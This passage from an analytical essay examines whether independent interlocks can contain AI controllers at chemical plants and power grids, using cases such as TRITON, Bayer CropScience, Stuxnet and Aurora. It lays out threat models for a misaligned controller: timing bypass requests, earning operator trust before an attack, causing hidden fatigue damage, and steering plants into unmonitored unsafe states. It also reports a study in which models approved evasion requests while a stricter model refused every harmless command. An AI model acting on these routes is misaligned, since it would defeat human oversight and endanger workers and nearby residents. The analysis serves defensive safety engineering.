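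But the interlocks also hid the errors. The Therac-20's good safety record was little evidence of whether its software would be safe without them. Similarly, years of operation behind a working SIS do not show what an AI controller would do if the owner later removed the SIS or merged it with the controller.

AECL recalled the Therac-25 in 1987. Inspectors had read the code that controlled the beam's energy and scanning and found no path that would make it act wrongly. But according to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, the code was too complex and their time too limited for them to have high confidence in it, so AECL retrofitted hardware interlocks that did not depend on the computer. A trained neural network is much harder to inspect than that code, so the case for independent interlocks is stronger for an AI controller.

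Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson found that designers of medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons often still replaced hardware back-ups with software. Where hardware back-ups remained, software often controlled them.

### The TRITON intrusion

In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers were Triconex models from Schneider Electric, with three processors that check one another. They were certified for use in SIL 3 functions. Part of the plant shut down in June, and the staff took this for an equipment fault. In August it happened again, and investigators found malicious software, now known as TRITON or Trisis, that the intruders had written for these controllers. The intruders had gained control of an engineering workstation for the safety system.

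The intruders tripped the plant by mistake. Their software caused a fault, a check between the redundant processors failed, and the controllers put the plant into its safe state. Nobody was hurt. FireEye, a security company that investigated the intrusion, judged that the intruders had probably not intended the shutdown and were developing the ability to cause physical damage. A US indictment unsealed in 2022 accused an employee of a Russian government research institute of taking part.

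The fail-safe design stopped the plant when a fault occurred inside the safety controllers themselves, which supports the interlock argument. But an error in the malicious software caused that fault, and more careful intruders might have changed the trips without causing one.

The case also counts against treating certification as proof of separation. The controllers were separate devices designed for safety, and their certificates covered how reliably the hardware worked and how carefully the manufacturer developed it. The weakness was in the network and the engineering tools. Each controller had a physical key switch meant to prevent changes during normal operation, and Schneider Electric reported that somebody had left it in the position that allows programming.

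An AI controller would already be inside the plant's networks, which these intruders had to break into. In an integrated plant with a shared workstation, passwords and software settings may be the only barrier between the controller and the trips.

### Nuclear rules on shared software faults

Three identical processors protect against one of them breaking, but not against an error in the program that all three run. If the program mishandles an unusual combination of readings, all three give the same wrong output at the same moment. Nuclear regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, and their main remedy is diversity, which means performing the same safety function with equipment or software different enough not to fail in the same way.

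Under the basic policy the United States adopted in 1993, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required applicants to assume that a software error could disable a digital protection system and to work through each accident in the plant's safety analysis on that assumption. If the result was unacceptable, they had to provide a different means of performing the function. The control room also needed displays and manual controls independent of the safety computers.

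In May 2023 the commission made the policy more flexible. Applicants can now use the plant's overall risk to argue that it needs no diverse automatic back-up. The policy still calls for independent manual controls, although an applicant may propose a comparably safe alternative.

The change is reasonable for accidental software errors, which will hardly ever coincide with a rare event such as a pipe break. But if a planning controller had information about an error in the protection software, it could create the conditions that trigger the error. The older method, which assumes that the software has failed, is the better test for such a controller.

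British guidance links the amount of diversity to the reliability the operator claims. The table summarises what ONR expects for a given accident sequence.

| Combined PFD required of the safety systems | Expected design |
|---|---|
| 0.01 or higher, for the less demanding faults | One channel of good quality |
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | At least two means of performing the function, segregated from other systems |
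| 0.000001 to 0.0001 | The means must also be diverse, with a detailed analysis of common causes |
| Below 0.000001 | More diverse systems, but preferably a design that does not depend on them |

ONR adds that operators should avoid relying only on software if they need a PFD below 0.0001. For complex technology, operators can claim a PFD no better than about 0.1 unless they can justify a better figure. They can still use programmable protection, but they can't claim extreme reliability by installing many copies of the same program.

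Regulators applied this reasoning to the EPR, a French-designed reactor. In 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators jointly objected that its control and safety systems were too closely interconnected. An additional safety system that does not use computers was then added to the British version, which EDF is building at Hinkley Point in south-west England. The extra system is expensive, and a small chemical works could not justify a similar one for every safety trip.

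### Protection that runs as software

In factories and electricity grids, protection is moving further from dedicated hardware. By 2025 the German companies Siemens and CODESYS were marketing virtual safety controllers, programs that run on ordinary industrial computers instead of dedicated devices. The owner can move one to another computer without rewiring a cabinet, and can run several on the same computer.

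An ordinary processor lacks the duplicate circuits with which a conventional safety controller checks itself, so the software has to detect hardware errors. One established method is to run the calculation a second time on coded numbers. In a simple version, the program multiplies every value by a large constant A, such as 65,521. The sum of two coded values is again a multiple of A:

A × x + A × y = A × (x + y)

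If a hardware fault corrupts the result at random, the chance that it is still a multiple of A is about one in 65,521. The program can therefore detect nearly all such faults, and the equipment connected to the valves can go to its safe state whenever no valid result arrives. A controller that simply stopped the virtual trip would therefore shut down the plant.

The code does not protect against a change to the program. If somebody raises the vessel's trip setpoint from 14 to 20 bar, the processor applies the new setpoint without error, so every coded result still passes the check. A virtual trip may also share a computer, a management program and an administrator's account with the basic process control system (BPCS). An AI agent that manages those computers could then affect the trip through its ordinary work, even if nobody meant to give it authority over safety.

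Electricity grids are going through a similar change. A protection relay measures current and voltage, and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault such as a short circuit. Older relays did this with coils and moving parts. Digital relays now combine protection with control and communication, and the Swiss company ABB sells software that can protect a whole substation from one computer. Unlike the trip on the gas vessel, a relay usually opens the breaker by energising a coil, so a relay that has stopped working leaves the breaker closed.

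An attack on Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025 reached relays of this kind. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by one of Poland's national computer emergency teams, describes damage at the substations that connect at least 30 wind and solar farms to the grid. At most of the sites, the attackers disabled the controllers that let the grid operator monitor and command the substation. In two cases they also disabled protection relays, which shut down and could not restart. According to the report, the installers would have closed the attackers' route into the relays if they had followed the manufacturer's recommendations.

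The farms kept generating electricity, although the operator could no longer control them remotely. CERT Polska judged that the attackers could have disrupted generation, but losing all 30 sites at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid. The sites produced only a small share of the country's electricity, which is what limited the damage in this case.

One would also expect a site that has lost its protection to keep generating, since a relay does nothing visible until a fault occurs. If a short circuit had followed, the disabled relays would not have opened their breakers, and the site would have depended on fuses or on other relays further up the line. The attackers had also cut the link through which a substation normally reports such problems to the grid operator.

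On the same day, attackers stopped three industrial controllers at a heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, reports that a steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. The operators reloaded the control programs from back-ups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. Maintenance was under way, and the company first assumed a contractor had made a mistake. An AI controller that caused a similar stoppage during maintenance might also escape suspicion at first.

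The Polish attackers destroyed equipment settings but did not try to steer the plants into danger. The incidents are therefore good evidence that outsiders can reach digital protection, but we can learn little from them about how much physical harm outsiders could do by disabling it.

### Restoring the separation, and what it costs

Supporters of the interlock argument can reply that all these weaknesses have known remedies. An owner can keep programmable protection and still prevent the controller from reaching it.

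A one-way link lets the SIS send readings to the control room without receiving anything back. It typically uses an optical fibre with only a transmitter at the safety end and only a receiver at the other, so no password or software error can reverse the flow. Operators can see the state of each trip, but they cannot reset a trip or set a bypass from their usual screens, so the site needs a separate panel with its own wiring. Engineers have to use a dedicated workstation to change a program and bring in updates on portable drives, which can carry malicious software.

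A one-way link blocks the controller's commands to the safety system but still lets the controller receive data from it. The controller can therefore compare the two pressure readings for the vessel and notice when a technician has inhibited the trip. The owner can reduce this advantage by sending the data to the operators' displays instead of the controller, but this loses some useful checks.

A key switch on the safety controller adds almost no cost because many models already have one. Its value depends on people turning it back and removing the key after every change, which did not happen at the Saudi plant. An alarm can warn the control room whenever the switch is out of its normal position. The owner should also find out whether the switch physically interrupts the circuit that allows programming, because then no command can override it. If the controller's software only reads the switch's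 position, an intruder who has altered that software may be able to bypass the switch.

The most robust remedy is a back-up that nobody can program. The relief valve already provides one for the gas vessel, and the owner could add a relay that closes the feed at 14 bar from its own transmitter. Suppose that a controller has found a way to disable the programmable trip. If the relief valve fails one time in ten, and the relay trip has a PFD of 0.0088 and fails independently of it, the chance that an attempt overpressures the vessel is:

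0.1 × 0.0088 = 0.00088

That is about one attempt in 1,100, compared with one in ten without the relay. The relay can't detect its own faults, so technicians have to test it more often to keep its PFD this low. If it wrongly stops the plant once in ten years, those shutdowns are in addition to the ones the programmable trip already causes. A large refinery with hundreds of safety functions could not sensibly duplicate them all, and would have to choose the ones that prevent the worst accidents.

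The relay also has to be maintained separately from the controller. HSE recommends diverse technology, physical separation, independent utilities, and independent maintenance and test procedures to prevent common-cause failures. If the controller writes the technicians' work orders, it can influence the relay through them, and a one-way link or key switch would not block that.

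## What happens when the AI is given authority over the interlocks

A controller that writes the technicians' work orders already has some influence over the interlocks, although premise 3 of the interlock argument is that it has no authority over them. A plant can meet this premise when the controller starts work and stop meeting it later without any intrusion, because the owner gives the controller more permissions to save time or avoid shutdowns.

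### From advice to the safety function

The table lists seven kinds of authority from weakest to strongest, with what each would allow at the gas vessel.

| Authority | What the controller might do | What still protects the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Advising operators | Recommend opening the control valve further | The operator, the trip, the relief valve |
| Moving setpoints | Raise the pressure target from 10 to 15 bar | Limits on the target, the trip, the relief valve |
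| Moving valves directly | Open the control valve fully | Limits on valve movement, the trip, the relief valve |
| Requesting bypasses | Ask a supervisor to inhibit the trip | The supervisor, the relief valve |
| Changing trip limits | Raise the trip setpoint from 14 to 20 bar | The relief valve |
| Writing safety logic | Add a condition under which the trip does not act | Reviewers and tests, the relief valve |
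| Being the safety function | Decide whether the shutdown valve closes | The relief valve |

Premise 3 holds if the AI can give advice, change setpoints or move valves, because the trip still closes the shutdown valve at 14 bar. Changing setpoints is much safer than moving valves only if the pressure target has a fixed limit, say 9 to 11 bar. Without one, the pressure loop will open the control valve fully if the AI sets the target to 15 bar.

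Even limited authority over trip limits is dangerous. Suppose the shutdown valve takes 90 seconds to close and the pressure keeps rising by 1 bar a minute until it has closed. A trip at 14 bar then stops the rise at 15.5 bar, just within the vessel's 16-bar rating. If the trip were moved to 15 bar, the pressure would reach 16.5 bar, and the vessel would depend on its relief valve even though every part of the trip had worked. A controller could truthfully recommend the change as a way to avoid unnecessary shutdowns.

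A controller that writes the safety logic could leave a flaw that a proof test would miss. For example, the program might ignore the transmitter only when a certain pump is running and a certain valve is shut. Logic with 20 on/off inputs has about a million input combinations, and testing one a minute on the real equipment would take two years. A computer can check them all in seconds if owners keep the logic simple. Timers and stored values make the check harder, and a neural network with continuous inputs has too many cases to check every one.

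### What AI controllers in working plants may do

The best-documented learned controller with direct authority over valves works at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese supplier of control systems, reported that an AI controlled both valves for 35 days from 17 January 2022. The AI had been trained on a simulator by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error.

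Yokogawa's announcement distinguishes AI that suggests setpoints to operators, AI that enters setpoints itself and AI that sets the valves. The controller at ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant sets the valves. The plant kept its existing interlocks, and the companies planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, fixed rules also limit what the controller can do, and operators can stop it and return to conventional control. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the AI was "never the only safety barrier".

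Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller after nearly a year of tests, in which it used 40% less steam than manual control. Sakura said in 2026 that the controller had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. These are the companies' own claims, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The accounts don't include how often the interlocks had to act. They are reasonable evidence that a learned controller can do a narrow job well for years, but they can't show how safe the column would be without its interlocks.

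Later installations have given AI more to do. In 2025 Yokogawa and the Saudi oil company Aramco announced that several AI agents of the same type were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. The column at Yokkaichi had only one such controller, so a review of Fadhili also has to consider what the agents can do together.

Language models are mostly used instead to help engineers write control programs. Siemens has sold an assistant that drafts controller code since 2024, and Taukoor and colleagues cite two research systems that turn written requirements into control logic. An engineer normally reviews the code before loading it. A separately written trip still protects the plant from a faulty control program.

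Some experimental systems let a language model act directly. Taukoor and colleagues describe one by Hofmann and colleagues in which a model changes values on a spray-coating machine in response to ordinary sentences. The system has no safety check between the model and the machine's controller, although Hofmann and colleagues note that one could be added. Without one, any protection has to come from the controller itself or from separate interlocks.

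### Why plants disable their own interlocks

Plants need to bypass safety functions during start-up, repair and proof tests, which makes premise 3 harder to defend.

Suppose the gas vessel also has a low-pressure trip, which closes the feed when the pressure is low because a sudden drop may mean a pipe has broken. The pressure in an empty vessel is always low, so the trip would prevent anyone from filling it. Designers can solve this with a start-up bypass that ends automatically once the pressure passes a set value or a timer runs out.

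Repairs are less predictable. If a trip needs votes from two of three transmitters and technicians bypass a faulty one, the logic can either trip on one vote from the remaining two or still require both. Tripping on one vote makes false shutdowns more likely, while requiring both lets a single hidden fault disable the trip.

A well-run site treats each bypass of a safety function as a temporary change to the plant's protection. The person requesting it records the reason, the hazard the function protects against, and what will replace the function in the meantime, such as an operator watching a separate gauge with a hand on the manual valve. Someone who is not responsible for meeting production targets approves the bypass for a fixed period. The control room displays it, the next shift hears about it at handover, and a technician confirms afterwards that the function works again. Many safety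 systems also have a physical key switch that must be on before any software bypass takes effect.

An AI agent could help manage interlock bypasses. It could find bypasses that have passed their time limit, or notice that two requests together would leave a vessel with no trip. The risk grows when the agent that controls the plant also drafts the bypass request, the risk assessment and the replacement measures, because the supervisor may then have no independent information for judging them.

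Repeated requests weaken the supervisor's check further. Suppose a supervisor rejects 90% of unjustified requests, and each decision is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of n such requests gets through is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

That gives 65% for ten requests and 88% for 20. A run of strange requests should make the supervisor suspicious, which would lower these figures. A controller that plans ahead would more likely make a single request when a bypass was plausible, for example after a real transmitter fault. One approved bypass is enough to remove the trip at a moment the controller has chosen, as the arithmetic of bypass windows showed.

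The key switch is a better safeguard if only a person can turn it and that person checks the plant first. It adds little if the person turns it whenever a prompt appears on the screen.

### The Bayer CropScience explosion

An explosion at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, on 28 August 2008 shows how bypassing an interlock can become routine. The vessel that exploded, a residue treater, broke down leftover methomyl, a toxic insecticide, in hot solvent. Operators were supposed to partly fill it with clean solvent and heat it to about 135°C before feeding in the waste. At that temperature, methomyl breaks down as fast as it arrives, but in a cooler vessel it accumulates and can release its heat all at once when it starts to react.

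The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes three interlocks meant to keep the feed valve closed until conditions were right. They checked the temperature, the pressure and the flow through the pipework that mixed, heated and cooled the liquid. Bypassing the temperature or pressure interlock required a password that the control room operators did not have. The operators bypassed the temperature interlock anyway, as some of them were used to doing. The programmers of a newly installed control system had also left the flow interlock bypassed.

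The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* adds that managers knew about similar bypasses in earlier operations. The password was meant to limit who could disable the interlock, but it could not prevent bypasses that managers already tolerated.

At about four in the morning, an operator began feeding waste into the nearly empty, unheated vessel. Two hours later the night shift went home without telling the day shift that the feed was running. The staff had found no methomyl crystals upstream and wrongly concluded that the unit had not yet made any methomyl. The unit had made methomyl that failed to crystallize, and the waste contained up to 40% methomyl instead of the usual 22%. Laboratory results had shown abnormally high concentrations, but the staff were busy with other faults and did not review them.

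By early evening the liquid was still only 60 to 65°C, but it then began to heat itself. The high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m. An operator suspected a blocked vent and sent two colleagues to look. The vessel exploded eight minutes later and killed both. Its relief system, designed for a methomyl concentration of no more than 1%, could not carry away the gas. Debris hit a steel shield around a nearby tank that held up to about 17 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, the chemical released at Bhopal, but the tank survived.

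A time limit on the bypass might have helped. The feed entered at about 5.7 litres a minute, so an eight-hour limit would have admitted about 2,700 litres, a third of the 8,300 litres in the vessel when it burst. When the bypass expired, the temperature interlock would have shut the feed valve because the vessel was still cold. The smaller quantity might still have exploded, but the day shift would have known from the closed valve that something was wrong.

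The interlocks at Bayer ran in the same control system that the operators used to run the unit, so disabling one required only a software command. An AI controller in that system with the right password could have done everything the operators and programmers did. It might also have had the same incentive. Stocks of methomyl were running low and the staff wanted to return to normal production, and the temperature interlock would have been an obstacle to an exploiting controller rewarded for a quick restart.

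But the case also supports the interlock argument, because the designers had correctly identified the hazard and installed an interlock against it. If nobody had been able to bypass the temperature interlock, the feed valve would have stayed closed and the accident could not have happened this way.

### Authority through other people

An AI system without permission to disable a trip can get one disabled if the people who have that permission follow its advice. The owner may still describe the system as advisory, and the plant's records will list a person's name for every command.

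The Yokkaichi project went through such a stage. For six months before the AI controlled the valves itself, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand. This was a sensible way to test the AI, but its influence on the column depended entirely on how often operators accepted its recommendations. An AI whose recommendations operators accept 99 times in 100 has nearly as much control as it would with direct access, although the one refusal may matter a great deal.

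Operators' trust in an AI can also grow over time. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that during the first 35 days, several operators telephoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They later became comfortable with it, and some now learn from its unusual moves. One described the current model's reliability as 100%. Their trust is understandable after years of good results, but it means that a strange valve movement no longer alarms them. If a planning controller had behaved well for long enough to earn that trust, its operators might mistake the start of an attack for another clever adjustment.

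The advice could also be about maintenance or alarms. A maintenance planner could recommend testing the trip every two years instead of every year, which would double its probability of failure on demand from hidden failures. An alarm assistant could advise operators to ignore a pressure alarm that had often been false. A human expert could make either suggestion, and both might be right. But one AI system may advise on operations, maintenance and alarms at the same time, and each recommendation may look reasonable to the person who sees only that one.

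Owners can reduce this influence by giving the people who approve bypasses information that does not pass through the AI system. For the vessel, that could be a separate pressure gauge and a written list of conditions under which nobody may disable the trip. The list helps because the AI can't persuade staff on a night shift to change it.

### Language models as judges of safety

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight other government agencies published guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The agencies came from the US, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) concludes that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make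 safety decisions" for these systems.

The agencies' reason is that AI can be unreliable. A language model can invent a plausible but false answer, and operators may act on it. The agencies also warn that staff who depend on AI can miss safety information that the AI has missed, and can lose the skills to run the plant by hand. They advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

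A smaller recommendation in the guidance is that owners log an AI system's decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. Investigators could then tell whether the AI or an operator had requested a bypass, although the log would not show that an operator had acted on the AI's advice. The guidance is voluntary, so it does not itself require plants to follow any of its recommendations.

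The Singapore study by Taukoor and colleagues supports the agencies' caution. None of the four models could reliably judge commands without knowing the machine's state, and even with the state, they got 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs right. When the researchers swapped the state values within each pair, the best model reversed both of its answers in 14 pairs, so it was responding to the values and not just to the presence of extra text.

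Taukoor and colleagues also tested requests to evade a protection, which are closer to what a misaligned controller might send. They gave 87 of these requests to Mistral 7B, a small model that translated ordinary sentences into controller changes. It proposed an action for 83 of them, and for 66 when told to refuse unsafe requests. Another ten requests included a claim, without evidence, that somebody had given approval, and the model proposed an action for all ten with or without the instruction to refuse.

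Stricter models had the opposite problem of blocking harmless commands. When Mistral Small 24B was asked to allow or deny commands and given only their text, it denied all 87 requests to evade a protection, but also all 49 commands that the researchers had labelled harmless. An owner would soon stop using a gatekeeper that refuses everything. When the model was also given the equipment's rules, it denied 85 of the 87 evasion requests and only 18 of the 49 harmless commands.

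The researchers never ran the commands on equipment, and they used small models, much weaker than the best ones of 2026. A stronger model with good data might judge nearly every command correctly. But no model, however capable, can distinguish two identical messages, and a claim of approval is only as reliable as the evidence for it. Greater capability also does not solve misalignment, because a planning controller could know that a command was dangerous and approve it for that reason.

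### The case for AI inside a safety function

Despite these results, learned systems could be useful for protection because they might act earlier than a conventional trip, which waits for one measurement to cross a limit. A model that compares many measurements might detect at 11 bar that the pressure is rising faster than it should for the current valve positions, and close the feed three minutes before the vessel reaches 14 bar. In a runaway reaction like the one at T2 Laboratories, acting early can matter more than relief capacity.

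A model could also reduce false trips by detecting when a sudden jump in one reading comes from a failing transmitter. Each avoided shutdown would remove a reason to bypass an interlock.

Whether these benefits justify the risk depends on how engineers connect the model to the trip. Suppose the model misses 10% of real demands and causes one false trip every two years. The fixed trip misses 0.88% of demands and causes one false trip every ten years. The results below assume that the two fail independently.

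| Arrangement | Demands missed | Demands missed if the AI withholds its signal | False trips per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trip alone | 0.88% | 0.88% | 0.1 |
| Either can close the valve | 0.088% | 0.88% | 0.6 |
| Both must agree | 10.8% | 100% | Almost none |

If either the AI or the interlock can close the valve on its own, a working AI makes the protection ten times as reliable but adds false trips. If the AI is misaligned and never signals a trip, the vessel is no worse off than before. If the valve closes only when both signal a trip, false trips almost disappear, but the AI can prevent a necessary trip by doing nothing.

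An AI that can only add trips is therefore compatible with premise 3, but one that can veto them is not. Unfortunately, an owner who wants fewer false trips wants that veto. A safer compromise is to let the AI report transmitters that look faulty so technicians can repair them, while the fixed trip still acts on its own. Even an AI that can only add trips must send its signal through a connection that cannot change the trip's program, and it needs its own transmitter if the owner wants the tenfold gain.

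### What standards and law allow

The main international document on this subject is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI published in 2024. It describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. It distinguishes AI that forms part of a safety function from AI that helps develop one, and treats AI outside the function according to whether it can still affect the function. For example, a controller with no access to a trip can still affect it indirectly by causing more demands on it.

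TR 5469 also sorts AI technologies into three classes by how well engineers can assure their safety. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class, the second needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is sufficient for the third. A small model with a few inputs is much easier to assure than a language model.

ISO and IEC have been preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, to turn this kind of advice into requirements. It was still in draft in 2025, and even after publication it would be an intermediate step, ranking below a full international standard. CISA and its partners observe that current AI standards mostly address ordinary computer systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants.

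EU law is more definite about machinery. The Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It also prohibits changes to settings or rules, by the machine or its operators, that could lead to a hazardous situation. This comes close to making premise 3 law. However, it is somewhat unclear how the regulation applies to models that stop learning before delivery, and it covers machines such as compressors, not a chemical plant as a whole.

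The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of products and uses. As adopted in 2024, it defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Many such components count as high-risk, and their providers must meet requirements on risk management, records, human oversight and accuracy. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. For AI in products that have their own EU safety legislation, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

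An AI trip for the gas vessel would probably fall under the later date if it protected a chemical works, because EU pressure equipment law covers devices that keep a vessel within its limits. The AI controller that moves the feed valve is harder to classify. It performs no safety function, but its failure could endanger people if the trip and relief valve did not work. To keep the controller out of the high-risk category, an owner would have to argue that the separate protection makes its failures harmless and show who can bypass that protection.

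## Dangerous states that the interlocks do not watch for

An interlock responds only to what it measures, even if nobody can bypass it. The gas vessel's trip compares one pressure reading with one limit, so it does not respond to metal that is too cold, a cracking weld or a poisonous impurity in the gas. Premise 4 of the interlock argument, that the protection covers every dangerous state the controller can bring about, therefore depends on whether the hazard analysts thought of all those states and gave each one a safeguard.

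### The protected region and the safe region

Quantities such as pressures, temperatures, flows and levels can describe the condition of a plant at any moment. The protected region is the set of conditions in which no trip acts, and it is determined by the trip setpoints. The safe region is the set of conditions that cause no injury or damage, which depends on the chemistry and the strength of the equipment. For premise 4 to hold, every condition that the controller can reach without causing a trip must be safe.

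Plants measure far more quantities than their interlocks act on. The Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant in which Alhazmi tested language models, has 41 measurements. Its interlocks act on five of them: the reactor's pressure and temperature, and the levels in three vessels. The 41 measurements form 820 pairs and 10,660 groups of three, so no hazard analysis team could discuss every combination.

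Two variables are enough to show how the regions can differ. Steel becomes brittle in the cold, so a vessel that holds 16 bar at ordinary temperatures may crack at a much lower pressure when very cold. Suppose the gas vessel can hold 16 bar down to −20°C, and its safe pressure falls by 0.4 bar for each degree below that. One trip acts if the pressure reaches 14 bar, and another acts if the metal cools to −45°C.

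| Metal temperature | Pressure | Safe pressure at that temperature | Does a trip act? | Is the vessel safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 10 bar | 16 bar | No | Yes |
| 20°C | 15 bar | 16 bar | Yes | Yes |
| −40°C | 5 bar | 8 bar | No | Yes |
| −40°C | 10 bar | 8 bar | No | No |

In the last row, the pressure is exactly on target and the temperature is within its limit, but the vessel could crack. If the metal can be anywhere between −45°C and 50°C, such combinations make up about 6% of the protected region. A faulty controller would seldom reach such a state by chance, but a planning controller could aim for one because it can influence both pressure and temperature.

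The owner could move the temperature trip to −25°C, where the safe pressure is 14 bar. Every state the interlocks allow would then be safe, but the plant could no longer operate at 5 bar and −40°C, a harmless state. A pressure limit that changes with the temperature would allow that state but would need more complicated logic.

### Where the gaps are

Combinations are one of six common kinds of gap.

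| Kind of gap | Example at the gas vessel | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Combination | Normal pressure in very cold metal | A pressure limit that depends on temperature |
| Slow damage | Repeated pressure swings crack a weld | A count of the swings, and inspections |
| Rate of change | The pressure rises too fast for the shutdown valve | A trip on the rate of rise |
| Unusual mode | Gas enters while the vessel still contains air | An oxygen measurement before filling |
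| Unmeasured quantity | Liquid collects at the bottom | A level transmitter |
| Harmful product | The gas leaves with a poisonous impurity | An independent analysis of the gas |

Slow damage includes fatigue, corrosion and fouling, a build-up of deposits that can block a pipe or the inlet of a relief valve. Suppose the designers expected the vessel's pressure to swing between 5 and 11 bar once a day, and the welds can survive 10,000 such swings, which would take about 27 years. A controller that swings the pressure once an hour would use up that life in 14 months without reaching the 12-bar alarm. Engineers commonly assume that the fatigue life of welded steel varies with the inverse cube of the stress range, so hourly swings of half the size would take about nine years to do the same damage.

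Damage of this kind also makes physical limits less reliable. A compressor that cannot exceed 12 bar protects a vessel rated for 16 bar, but not if corrosion has weakened the vessel so much that it fails at 11 bar. The compressor's limit can be relied on only as long as inspectors keep confirming the vessel's strength.

Rates of change matter because the pressure keeps rising while the shutdown valve closes:

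highest pressure = trip setpoint + rate of rise × response time

With a setpoint of 14 bar and a response time of 90 seconds, the trip keeps the vessel below 16 bar only if the pressure rises by less than 1.33 bar a minute. At 3 bar a minute, a trip that worked as specified would still let the pressure reach 18.5 bar if the relief valve did not open.

Unusual operating modes put equipment in conditions its designers may not have considered. Alhazmi notes that process safety incidents are concentrated in start-up and shutdown. In one case recorded by IChemE, Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, a design contractor had called a valve unnecessary but had not warned that it was unsafe. Someone closed it during start-up, which exposed a row of heat exchangers to the full upstream pressure. The last exchanger, designed for about 3.4 bar, burst at about 28 bar and caused a major fire.

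Normal operation also carries risk. HSE's *About Electrical, Control and Instrumentation (E, C&I)* attributes releases of hazardous substances to poor control of process conditions, especially during normal operation. This is compatible with Alhazmi's point, because plants spend far more hours running than starting up.

A plant may also measure the wrong quantity. *Chapter 33. Control*, from Kletz's casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a firefighting water supply with a low-pressure alarm. Somebody shut off the supply by mistake, but water trapped in the pipe kept the pressure up, so the alarm stayed silent. The instrument measured pressure correctly, but its users needed to know whether water was available.

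A plant may make a harmful product even when a complete set of process measurements looks normal. For example, a gas plant that removes too little hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous and corrosive, can still run at its usual pressures and temperatures. Plants usually guard against this with a separate laboratory or analyser that can hold the product back. If the controller also adjusts the analyser or chooses which samples to test, that protection is no longer independent.

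### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz

The best-known attempt to cause slow damage through a control system is Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010. It targeted the fast-spinning centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, Iran. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two separate attack routines. The earlier one interfered with the plant's protection system, so it mainly concerns premise 2. The later one changed the rotors' speed and left the protection system intact, so it is a better test of premise 4.

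The protection system was designed to isolate a failing centrifuge so that the others could keep running. Langner expected it to do the same if the manipulation cracked a rotor. The system could therefore work as designed without preventing the damage, because it responded to failing centrifuges and not to the manipulation that made them fail. It did limit how far each failure could spread.

Langner argues that the attackers chose not to destroy many centrifuges at once. Iranian engineers would have investigated hundreds of simultaneous failures and could have found the cause fairly easily. Rotors that broke early were less noticeable because the centrifuges were an old, unreliable design and the staff were used to replacing them. A misaligned controller would have a similar advantage in any plant where equipment often breaks.

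Langner says it is unclear how much damage Stuxnet did, partly because nobody has published how many controllers it infected. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* found that more centrifuges broke than would be expected even for this model, and considered Stuxnet a possible cause. Mechanical or operating problems could also explain the breakages. The attackers' intent is easier to infer from the code than the damage they did.

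### The Aurora generator test

A generator has to turn in step with the electricity grid before an operator connects it. If a circuit breaker connects them out of step, the grid forces the generator into step and puts a violent twisting load on its shaft. In 2007, Idaho National Laboratory deliberately did this several times to a diesel generator in an experiment called the Aurora test. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, reports that the mechanical stress eventually damaged the machine.

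Engineers disagree about whether the generator's normal protection was working. GE Digital Energy's *Aurora Vulnerability Mitigation Techniques using UR Technology* (2015) states that the test ran without a synchronism check, which stops a breaker from closing when the two sides are out of step, because the experimenters assumed that attackers would already have defeated it. Control Global's *Misconceptions about Aurora* states that independent consultants set up the protection to industry standards and that all of it was active, including the synchronism check. Power Magazine also reports that nobody disabled such equipment.

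If GE's account is right, the test shows what can happen after attackers get past an interlock, which is a failure of premise 2 or 3 of the interlock argument. If Control Global's account is right, a standard set of working safeguards did not cover a dangerous state, which is a failure of premise 4.

Other evidence shows that the gap is real, whoever is right about the test. Zeller (2010), in *Myth or Reality*, reviewed the usual protective functions of a generator and concluded that they are not sufficient against a well-executed attack of this kind. Each function measures its own quantity, and most act after a delay so that harmless fluctuations do not disconnect the generator. The delays are sensible for ordinary faults but give an attack time to cause damage.

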